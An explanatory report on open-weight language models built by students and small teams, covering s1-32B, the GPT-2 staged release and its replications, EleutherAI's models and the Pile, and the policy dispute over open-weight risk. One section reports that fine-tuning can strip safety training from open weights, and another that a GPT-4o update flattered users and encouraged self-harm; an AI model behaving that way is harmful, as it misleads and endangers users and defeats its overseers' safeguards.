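# Open language models from students and small teams, and the dispute over open-weight risk

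## What an open-weight release is, and why team size matters

An open-weight language model is a text-generating program whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models but does not release their weights. Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others, publish theirs. Small teams have also published weights since 2019. Here, "small teams" covers students, volunteers, university groups, and companies that had at most a few dozen staff when they released the model.

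These small releases often come up in arguments over regulation. A team of students may have trained its model from nothing, or it may have spent half an hour altering one that a large company gave away, and the two cases support very different conclusions about what a restriction could achieve. People commonly overlook this difference when they argue that nobody can restrict open weights, and nobody should try, because a few students can build a model that spreads within weeks.

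### One model, several makers

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight that sets its strength (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The "32B" in a model's name means that it has 32 billion weights.

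The history of one such model, s1-32B, introduces most of the terms a newcomer needs. Engineers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, first trained a model from scratch. They started with weights that encoded nothing and had the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The result was a base model, which can continue a text but has no particular use yet. Alibaba then adapted it to follow instructions and released the weights under the name Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

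In *s1*, a group led from Stanford University (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and had a closed Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out its reasoning and an answer to each. They cut the set to 1,000 examples, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help grade and sort them, and trained Alibaba's model on those. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the data-centre chips (GPUs) then standard for this work.

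Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples, and distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Stanford group did both at once. Their model is a derivative of Alibaba's because they made it by altering the weights of Alibaba's model. They published the new weights, so anyone can make further derivatives.

People often modify open-weight models and share the results. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as family trees. Granite 3.1, a model from IBM, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Five of its eighteen direct offspring were fine-tunes, and the other thirteen were quantizations, copies with the weights rounded to fewer digits so that they fit on cheaper hardware. *Economies of Open Intelligence*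 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries who now do little but shrink, fine-tune and repackage other people's models.

### What a release may include

An open-weight release usually includes the model's weights and the code needed to run them. The developer may also include the training code, the training data or a description of it, and snapshots of the model saved during training. A licence sets the terms of use.

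Open-weight and open-source models differ in how much the developer releases along with the weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition of open-source AI. Under it, users must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. For that they need the weights, the full training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally or practically share, but they must still describe it completely, including how they obtained and filtered it.

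Most models that the press calls open source fail this test. Meta's Llama models came without training code and under a restrictive licence. By contrast, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3's training data, code, intermediate snapshots and training logs along with its weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

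Anything a developer withholds about a model's training is also missing from the models built on it. Muennighoff and colleagues published the weights, code and 1,000 training examples for s1-32B, but they fine-tuned it from a Qwen model whose training text nobody outside Alibaba can inspect. They call s1-32B fully open, though by the Open Source Initiative's standard only the 26 minutes of fine-tuning at the end of its training are open source.

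Licences vary as much as contents. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the Olmo models, divides them into permissive and custom licences. Permissive licences let anyone use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the notice, while custom ones add conditions. Some custom licences forbid certain uses, and others set a revenue limit. For example, a company that sells access to Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. Lambert notes that courts have hardly tested such terms. Laufer and colleagues found that derivative models tend to have more permissive licences than their parent models, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms.

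### What changes once the weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open weights. More people get access, they can customise the model further, and they can run it on their own machines. The developer can neither withdraw the weights nor monitor how people use them. These properties explain the worry about open weights as well as their appeal. A hospital can use a model without sending patient records off site, and a researcher can examine the inside of a model that would otherwise be available only through a chat window.

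Customising a model can include removing its safeguards. A company that serves a model from its own machines usually adds filters to catch dangerous requests and answers, but a user who runs the model privately can leave them out. Refusals trained into the weights take more work to remove, though often not much. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make removal harder. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety training by accident.

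Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, and this property of open release needs the fewest qualifications. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If it had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept working. Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can post it elsewhere. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, call release one-directional because a company can publish a closed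 model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public.

After releasing a model's weights, the developer loses sight of how people use it. Many users, however, pay a hosting company to run large models for them, and that company can log requests and cut off customers just as OpenAI can. But nobody can make every user go through such a host.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting provider because of the hardware required. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the release of a model from practical access to it. The paper calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its day, needs at least eight H100s even when compressed, which cost about $200,000 without a server. Renting is cheaper to start with, and small distilled models run on a personal computer. The worry about anonymous private use therefore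 applies fully to small models, while Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

### Three ways a small team produces a model

A small team can train a base model from scratch, adapt a model that someone else has released, or distil from a stronger one. Teams often combine the last two, as in s1. Training from scratch costs much more than either.

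Engineers measure that cost as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which they count in FLOP. Many laws set their thresholds by it. A rule of thumb, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses to compare models, puts it at

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, two to pass the token through the network and four to work out how the weight should change. For Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model's paper, *Apertus* (2025), estimates 6.74 × 10²⁴ from a fuller calculation. The main run used about six million GPU-hours on a public supercomputer.

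The rule also applies to fine-tuning. Training a 32-billion-weight model takes the same compute per token in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so the difference in total compute comes from the number of tokens. Olmo 3's 32B model was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase. s1-32B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. At a generous estimate of 10,000 tokens per example, one pass over them would be ten million tokens, or 1/550,000 as many.

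Training costs differ accordingly. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The 26-minute training run for s1 used about seven GPU-hours, or $14 at the same rate. That $14 covers only the last step in making the model. It excludes salaries, test runs, the fees for Gemini's answers and, above all, whatever Alibaba spent on Qwen.

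Adaptation can also take much more computing than this. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) reports that training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from late 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours, of which everything after the base model took 5,000, or under 0.2%. The corresponding stage of Olmo 3 took about nine of the 56 days, because the team ran each step several times with different settings and added a long phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and an algorithm rewards correct answers. A team that wants a strong reasoning model and has no stronger one to copy from may need a cluster for that stage as well.

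The routes depend on other developers to different degrees, which matters for the policy argument. A team that trains a base model has shown that people outside the big laboratories have the knowledge and can find the computers, and withholding weights would not have stopped it. A team that adapts a released model has shown only that the original was available, and it could not have done the work if the owner had kept the weights private. Distillation falls in between because it needs the stronger model's answers but not its weights. It therefore works on closed models too, as the Stanford group's use of Gemini shows, and a rule against open weights would not prevent that. Bengio and colleagues add that distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it can spread advanced abilities quickly but cannot by itself push past the best models.

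This report uses DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as comparisons for small teams, though both companies are young, release their weights and are sometimes described as plucky outsiders. DeepSeek-AI's well-known figure of $5.576 million for training DeepSeek-V3 covers only the final run, priced at rental rates, and by DeepSeek-AI's own account excludes all earlier research and experiments. The company trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At the roughly $25,000 that Solaiman and colleagues quote for an H100, the chips alone would cost about $50 million. Dina (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* that by June 2026 DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of $59 billion.

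Moonshot was founded only in early 2023, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI* (2026). In July 2026 it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, and on 27 July it published the weights of Kimi K3, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The models such companies can build and give away determine what a dozen students have to work with, but don't show what the students can do.

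### Three questions for the history

If outsiders can soon rebuild a model that its developer withholds, withholding it only delays access, and the dispute is then about how long the delay lasts and what anyone does with that time. Only models trained from scratch provide direct evidence of whether outsiders can do this, and the answer may change as the leading models grow more expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

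A safety test or legal review costs about the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand, so a rule aimed at the largest companies can burden a university group the most. Governments have therefore considered exemptions for open-weight models as well as stricter duties. Much of that debate is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Exempting teams by size raises another difficulty, since having fewer developers doesn't make a model safer.

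Casper and colleagues observe that long supply chains, often spread over several jurisdictions, make it harder to settle who is accountable for harm after a model's release. Suppose somebody strips the safeguards from a copy of s1-32B and uses it for fraud. Alibaba trained the base model, the Stanford group fine-tuned it on examples written by a Google model, Hugging Face may have hosted the file, and a stranger made the last change. The stranger is the obvious culprit but also the hardest to find. The students are easier to identify, but they cannot recall the model and may well have graduated by the time of the fraud.

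## 2019: Students rebuild GPT-2 while OpenAI withholds it

The argument that withholding weights is futile goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI described the model in a paper but kept the largest version private. Before OpenAI released it, two master's students at Brown University trained their own version from scratch and published the weights. An undergraduate in Munich also tried to rebuild GPT-2 and announced that he would publish the result, then decided not to. None of the three had OpenAI's weights, so their attempts show how far outsiders could get without them.

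### Why OpenAI held the model back

GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages, and it could write a coherent page or more on a subject the user chose. But according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on topics common in its training text, such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

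OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. People could already do this by hand, but a text generator would make it cheaper. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It published a version less than a tenth of the size, along with code for generating text.

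OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but argued that withholding it would initially limit how many organisations could do so and give everyone more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, lists the purposes of this extra time: testing the model for bias, preparing for misuse and letting society adapt.

Many in the press and on Twitter said OpenAI wanted publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the model. Critics had argued that Photoshop also made fakery easier and caused no disaster. The article replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

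In May 2019 OpenAI turned its one-off decision into a procedure called staged release. It would publish models from smallest to largest, studying how people used each one before releasing the next. Meanwhile it would share the larger versions privately with selected partners. Before each release it would weigh how easily people could produce coherent text with the next model, what misuse it had seen, how useful the model would be, and how soon somebody else was likely to publish an equivalent. Bad news from a partner or malicious use of a released model could delay the next release.

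The table shows the four steps and the average credibility score, out of 10, that people gave each model's text in a survey by Cornell University, one of the partners.

| Release | Weights | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1,558 million | 6.91 |

The procedure treats the record of a small model as a guide to the next larger one, which fails if misuse becomes worthwhile only once the text is good enough. OpenAI also chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that outside auditors may fear losing early access if they report unflattering results, and proposes that a neutral board decide who gets access.

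### How the Brown students rebuilt GPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen had no experience of language modelling when they began. They published their model in August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they built the model.

The students first needed the training text. OpenAI had not published its dataset, WebText, but had explained that it took pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's net count of votes. The students used an existing archive of Reddit posts to collect links from those with more than three upvotes. They dropped links to videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to contain usable text. They also left out Wikipedia, because many tests of language models draw on it and a model trained on the test material would score too well.

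Next they extracted the text of each page and kept only the English. Popular articles appear on many sites with small changes, so they also removed near-copies. They broke each document into 5-grams, short overlapping runs of text, and measured how much the sets from two documents overlapped. Comparing every pair among millions of documents would take far too long, so they used locality-sensitive hashing, which usually gives similar documents matching fingerprints, and compared only the likely matches. They removed documents with a similarity above 0.5, and then any shorter than 128 tokens, which tended to be less coherent.

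The students named the result OpenWebText. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists it at 8,013,769 documents and about 40 gigabytes, almost exactly the size of OpenAI's set. The contents differed, however. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* notes that OpenAI had not disclosed how it cleaned its text, and the students had to guess. When OpenAI later published 260,000 documents from WebText, the students found that OpenAI had kept shorter texts than they had and capped the length at 1,024 tokens, while they had set no maximum.

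The students built their model by adapting the code of Grover, a GPT-2-style generator of news articles from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They changed the code to match GPT-2's training objective and kept most of the settings. Grover's developers had followed OpenAI's example and withheld their own largest models, but their published code saved the students much of the work. The students also used OpenAI's program for splitting text into tokens, which it had released with its small models.

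Google supplied the computing through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that gives researchers free time on its AI chips (TPUs). Gokaslan and colleagues valued it at about $50,000. OpenAI probably spent a similar amount. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the original run took 32 TPU chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. So the students relied on a sponsor rather than a cheaper way to train GPT-2. Anyone without a sponsor would have had to pay a similar amount or use slower, cheaper hardware.

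The students compared the two models by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token at position i. A perplexity of 20 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Gokaslan and colleagues report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets.

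That is good evidence that they had built a comparable model, though perplexity does not measure how well a text persuades a reader. In the sample they published, the prompt angrily rejected the idea that recycling is good for the world. The model continued with a rant against recycling, moved on to concerns about plastic in the oceans, and ended by inviting the reader to join a recycling network.

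They gave two reasons for publishing the weights. The first was that delaying release improves security only if a model is hard to replicate, and if two newcomers could replicate one, so could an "overwhelming number" of others. The second was that withholding models would also deprive people of a way to detect fakes, since Grover's developers had found that the best tool for spotting machine-written text was a model that could write it.

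### Leahy's announcement and change of mind

Connor Leahy, who later helped found the volunteer research group EleutherAI, was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. According to his technical post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, the work took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800. Google again provided the chips. Leahy wrote that whenever he ran short of computing power, he asked the research-cloud team for more, and they usually provided it without a formal application.

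Leahy argued in his first essay that publishing a text generator might push people to deal with misinformation they already faced. The LessWrong forum post *The Hacker Learns to Trust* quotes a much-highlighted passage from the essay, in which Leahy wrote that people who let an automatic detector decide what they can trust have only moved their trust from their own judgement to the machine's.

A week later he announced that he would keep the model private. During that week he had spoken for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI. They told him about dangers he had not considered, but he remained unconvinced. He changed his mind because of a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

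Leahy said that he stood by most of his first essay, but he had come to think that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2 itself. He was persuaded by the argument that someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and that by then researchers would need an established habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. If outsiders overrode every developer who delayed a release, developers would learn that they lost credit by being cautious and got nothing in return.

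His model was also poor. He had made mistakes in evaluating it, including letting training text leak into his test, and OpenAI helped him measure it properly. *Addendum*, his post on the results, gives its perplexity on three standard tests as 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29, against 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51 for GPT-2. He doubted that it wrote even as well as the smallest version OpenAI had published. He used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but OpenAI's paper left out details such as the learning-rate schedule, which sets how far the weights move at each step. He had also used a different algorithm for updating the weights, to save memory.

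A commenter on LessWrong argued that this made his decision symbolic, since he was giving up something nobody needed. Leahy partly agreed, but he still thought a more skilled group could save computing by starting from his weights. He had already published his code and the largest GPT-2 model then available to the public, which was slightly larger than OpenAI's 345-million-weight version.

The failure also weakens the claim that almost anyone could have rebuilt GPT-2. These two student attempts had similar resources, but only one succeeded. Leahy's model fell far short, and he did not know this until after he had announced it.

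### Other replications, and the full release

In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model. Hugging Face had decided not to release a large version, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, had released only a 345-million-weight version of its own text generator. Nvidia, the chip maker, had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion weights.

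So for part of those six months the weights stayed off the internet because several groups chose not to publish them. Such restraint is fragile. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* refers to the "unilateralist's curse", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described: when any one of several people can take an irreversible step, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. If six groups each had an independent 10% chance of publishing their model, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The real groups were talking to one another, which should lower the figure, but they could not force two students at Brown who disagreed to hold back.

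OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. It said it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but that it could not be aware of every threat. Its partners had shown that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had first selected some of the better GPT-2 samples.

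Work on detection had gone less well than the Brown students hoped. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it too weak to use alone. If 1% of the posts on a site are machine-written, for example, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the human-written posts, only about one in six flagged posts is machine-written. OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

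In August, OpenAI had planned to publish the full model within a few months, and by November other developers had released larger ones. It also cited the Cornell scores. Readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. OpenAI did not say that the Brown release had prompted its decision.

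### How far the replication argument goes

AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, correctly concludes that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done what the students did. Withholding the weights therefore could not stop a determined and well-funded group, but for about six months, until the students published their version, it kept GPT-2 from people who would download a model but never train one themselves.

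The replication does not settle whether the six months were worthwhile. OpenAI and its partners used the time to test how convincing the text was, measure how hard it was to detect, and publish about 250,000 samples from each version for other researchers to study. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) observes that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. It contrasts GPT-2 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer also planned to let people try a hosted version before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked them after 12 days. By comparison, OpenAI had a usable amount of time for research.

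Nobody can say how much harm the delay prevented. The lack of visible misuse could mean that GPT-2 was never dangerous, or that the slow release gave people time to prepare. The first seems more likely, since misuse did not visibly rise once the students' model was public, though people had only a few months to look for it. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a later essay in which Clark reflected on the decision and compared forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

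The replication is also weak evidence about larger models. A model with ten times the weights, trained on ten times the text, needs 100 times the compute. At 2019 prices that would have cost $5 million instead of the students' $50,000, which is more computing than a student could expect Google to donate. The engineering is harder too. Leahy already had trouble fitting 1.5 billion weights into the memory of his chips, and a much larger model has to be split across many chips. Developing a leading model now costs thousands of times what Gokaslan and Cohen needed.

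However, the cost of matching any particular model keeps falling. In January 2026, Karpathy could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests by training a model for three hours on eight H100 chips, for about $73. Willison quotes Karpathy's calculation that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Withholding a model therefore delays others for only a limited time, though the delay is longer when the model is expensive and the developer also keeps its methods private. OpenAI had published a paper explaining how GPT-2 worked and where its training text came from, which made the students' job much easier.

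### The dataset that outlived the model

Once OpenAI published the original weights in November 2019, people had little reason to use the students' copy. But OpenAI never released its training code or the full WebText dataset, so OpenWebText, the students' version of the dataset, remained useful. Facebook used it in training RoBERTa, a model for analysing text, and OpenAI then built its GPT-2 detector on RoBERTa. The students therefore helped with detecting machine-written text through their data rather than their model.

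For years nobody counted the downloads, because the students kept the files on Google Drive. After the dataset appeared on Hugging Face, it became the most downloaded of about 20,000 there, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*. Downloads peaked at about 1.2 million in February 2023 and were still close to 500,000 a month that spring. Gokaslan and Cohen attributed the surge to excitement over chatbots. These figures count file requests, and one person can generate many by running a training script repeatedly. A Hugging Face listing from 2024 shows only 30,200 downloads.

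## 2020 to 2022: Volunteers train open models from scratch

In July 2020, a year after deciding not to publish his version of GPT-2, Connor Leahy helped start a volunteer group that set out to rebuild GPT-3 and give it away. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper that May. It had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and could do a new task given a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI sold access to it through an online service and kept the weights private.

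The group, EleutherAI, never produced a model of that size, but by February 2022 it had published a series of smaller ones, the largest with 20 billion weights. Its members needed someone else's computers, but they trained every model from scratch, so the models are direct evidence of what volunteers could build without anyone else's weights.

### A chat server with borrowed computers

EleutherAI began as a half-serious exchange on Discord, a chat service. According to the group's retrospective on its first year (EleutherAI, 2021), Leahy still had the free Google chips from his GPT-2 project, it was the height of the pandemic, and nobody expected to get very far. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the server, read nearly all of the discussion and offer to help. Stella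 Biderman, one of the group's leaders, later told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was holding back research on the model's abilities, limitations and biases.

In January 2021 the group announced that CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, would lend it enough GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return the volunteers would thank CoreWeave publicly, try to distil the model into a cheaper version and publish the weights. No money changed hands, but CoreWeave had commercial reasons to take part. According to the announcement, it wanted to break Microsoft's monopoly. A year later it was selling access to the finished model a week before the weights came out.

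By mid-2021 the volunteers had code that could train a model with 175 billion weights, but a worldwide chip shortage had delayed the hardware. They eventually borrowed 96 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chips before the H100. Training the 20-billion-weight model on them took 1,830 hours, or about 11 weeks. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, GPT-3 needed five to six times as much compute, so matching it on the same machines would have taken around 14 months. The borrowed chips therefore limited how large a model the volunteers could train.

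Jack Clark, who while at OpenAI had tried to talk Leahy out of publishing GPT-2, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2021), that he might not agree with all of EleutherAI's arguments but was glad it had published them. He found it odd that Google was supplying chips for these replications without explaining why, and wondered whether it wanted such models to spread.

### The Pile

The volunteers also needed text to train on. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so twelve volunteers assembled a substitute. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 gibibytes of English from 22 sources, including biomedical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Filtered web pages made up only 18% of the mix, and OpenWebText2, an extension of the Brown students' dataset, another 10%. The compilers repeated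 the sources they thought best, so one pass through the Pile includes Wikipedia three times.

They chose this variety because they expected it to teach a model more than web pages alone would. In their tests, GPT-2-sized models trained on the Pile predicted all 22 kinds of text better than similar models trained on web crawls.

Large companies used the Pile too. Meta trained its OPT models partly on it, and so did Microsoft and Nvidia with a model of 530 billion weights. AI21 Labs used it for its commercial model, Jurassic-1, but never announced this. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers found out by getting the model to reproduce its training text, and that AI21 then confirmed it privately.

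Books3, which made up about 12% of the mix, caused trouble. A volunteer had copied the collection from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for e-books. The compilers openly documented where the books came from. In 2025 EleutherAI released Common Pile v0.1, a dataset of public-domain and openly licensed text.

### GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

The first two models, both called GPT-Neo, had 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. Their makers considered them practice and left them on a hard drive for months before publishing them in March 2021. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times, which surprised the group. GPT-J followed in June. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki did most of the work, using Google chips that would otherwise have sat idle while the group waited for CoreWeave. InfoQ (2021) reported that training took about five weeks.

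The table below draws on EleutherAI's model cards for *GPT-Neo 2.7B* and *GPT-J 6B*, and on the paper about the largest model, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022). The compute figures come from the six-operations rule, which gives about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for training GPT-3.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Hardware | Compute (FLOP) | Main authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
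| GPT-Neo 2.7B | March 2021 | 420 billion | Google TPUs | 6.8 × 10²¹ | 5 |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 402 billion | 256-core block of Google TPUs | 1.4 × 10²² | 2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 472 billion | 96 Nvidia A100s | 5.7 × 10²² | 17 |

The total of 472 billion tokens is calculated from the paper's settings, 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each. EleutherAI's later retrospective puts the total at 400 billion. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, the final run would have cost about $350,000, seven times the value of the computing that Google gave the Brown students.

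The team could train a model of that size only once, so it could not test different learning rates. It estimated one from those OpenAI had published for two sizes of GPT-3. Leahy had no published learning rate to work from when he tried to copy GPT-2. The volunteers found a small coding mistake too late to start again, though later tests suggested that it did no harm. More than once they forgot to clear the disk that held the model's snapshots, and the run crashed. They had planned to stop after about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had with GPT-3, but the model was still improving, so they let it continue. A few months later DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published evidence that developers had been training their models on too little text for their size.

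Black and colleagues compared the results with those of the GPT-3 models that OpenAI was selling. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, with no worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes of its models, and the size given for Curie is an estimate.

| Test | GPT-J-6B | GPT-3 Curie (6.7B) | GPT-NeoX-20B | GPT-3 Davinci (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: supply a passage's last word | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
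| HellaSwag: choose the likeliest continuation | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| TriviaQA: answer factual questions | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-J was about as good as Curie, so two volunteers with a sponsor had matched a commercial product within about a year. GPT-NeoX-20B did better than Curie on most tests but trailed Davinci on nearly all language tests, most clearly on factual knowledge. Its arithmetic was unusually good for its size. Black and colleagues attributed this to the amount of mathematics in the Pile. They warned against taking it as a sign of better reasoning, because other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on the sums that appeared most often in its training text.

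### BLOOM and the size of academic projects

In July 2022 BigScience, a research collaboration organised by Hugging Face, published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3. About a thousand researchers took part in the project. They trained BLOOM for three and a half months on 384 A100s in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The training data was 366 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly seven times the compute used for GPT-NeoX-20B.

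BLOOM was an academic model, but BigScience, which built it, was not a small team. An exemption for non-commercial research would cover both BigScience and EleutherAI, although BigScience had a national supercomputer and EleutherAI was waiting for a cloud company to deliver chips. Phang and colleagues at EleutherAI contrast their group's public server with BigScience's invitation-only one. BigScience released BLOOM under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses, while EleutherAI let people use its models for almost anything.

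Biderman and another EleutherAI member joined BigScience, and both groups' models were unusually open. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the Allen Institute's first open-source model, names BLOOM and EleutherAI's later Pythia models as the most open models before OLMo, because their developers had published the data, training code and snapshots as well as the weights.

### EleutherAI's case for release

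Leahy had kept his GPT-2 private to protect a norm of caution, and he was now helping to publish a much stronger model. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives the group's reasons.

The group's argument for open models begins with safety research. To work out how a model reaches its answers, researchers need to see its weights and internal calculations, which a paid text service doesn't show them. They also need a large model, because some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, aren't noticeable in smaller ones. GPT-3 had already been in use without catastrophe, so the group thought models of that size were safe enough to study in the open, and it wanted the research done before more dangerous ones arrived.

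The second argument is that capable actors would build such models anyway. EleutherAI estimated that more than 99% of any damage from GPT-3 came from OpenAI publishing the paper, which showed that a simple method worked if the developer spent enough. EleutherAI listed similar models from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Huawei and others, and cited OpenAI's own estimate that its lead would last six months at best. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought those actors could get a model whatever EleutherAI did.

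Black and colleagues also argued that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B would mainly help researchers with little money, because the companies pushing hardest on AI's abilities already had better models. They objected that the people who wanted to keep large models from the public were not proposing to give them up themselves, and that governments and corporations were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm.

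### Objections

EleutherAI's history counts against part of the second argument. The group wrote that if volunteers with donated computing could build such a model, "then just about anyone can". But the volunteers needed computing from Google and CoreWeave, and about 20 months after the GPT-3 paper they had a model with a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. The other developers on the group's list were large companies or well-funded institutes. As with GPT-2, OpenAI could not keep the technology from rich competitors, but a fraudster or harasser who could never have trained such a model could download GPT-J.

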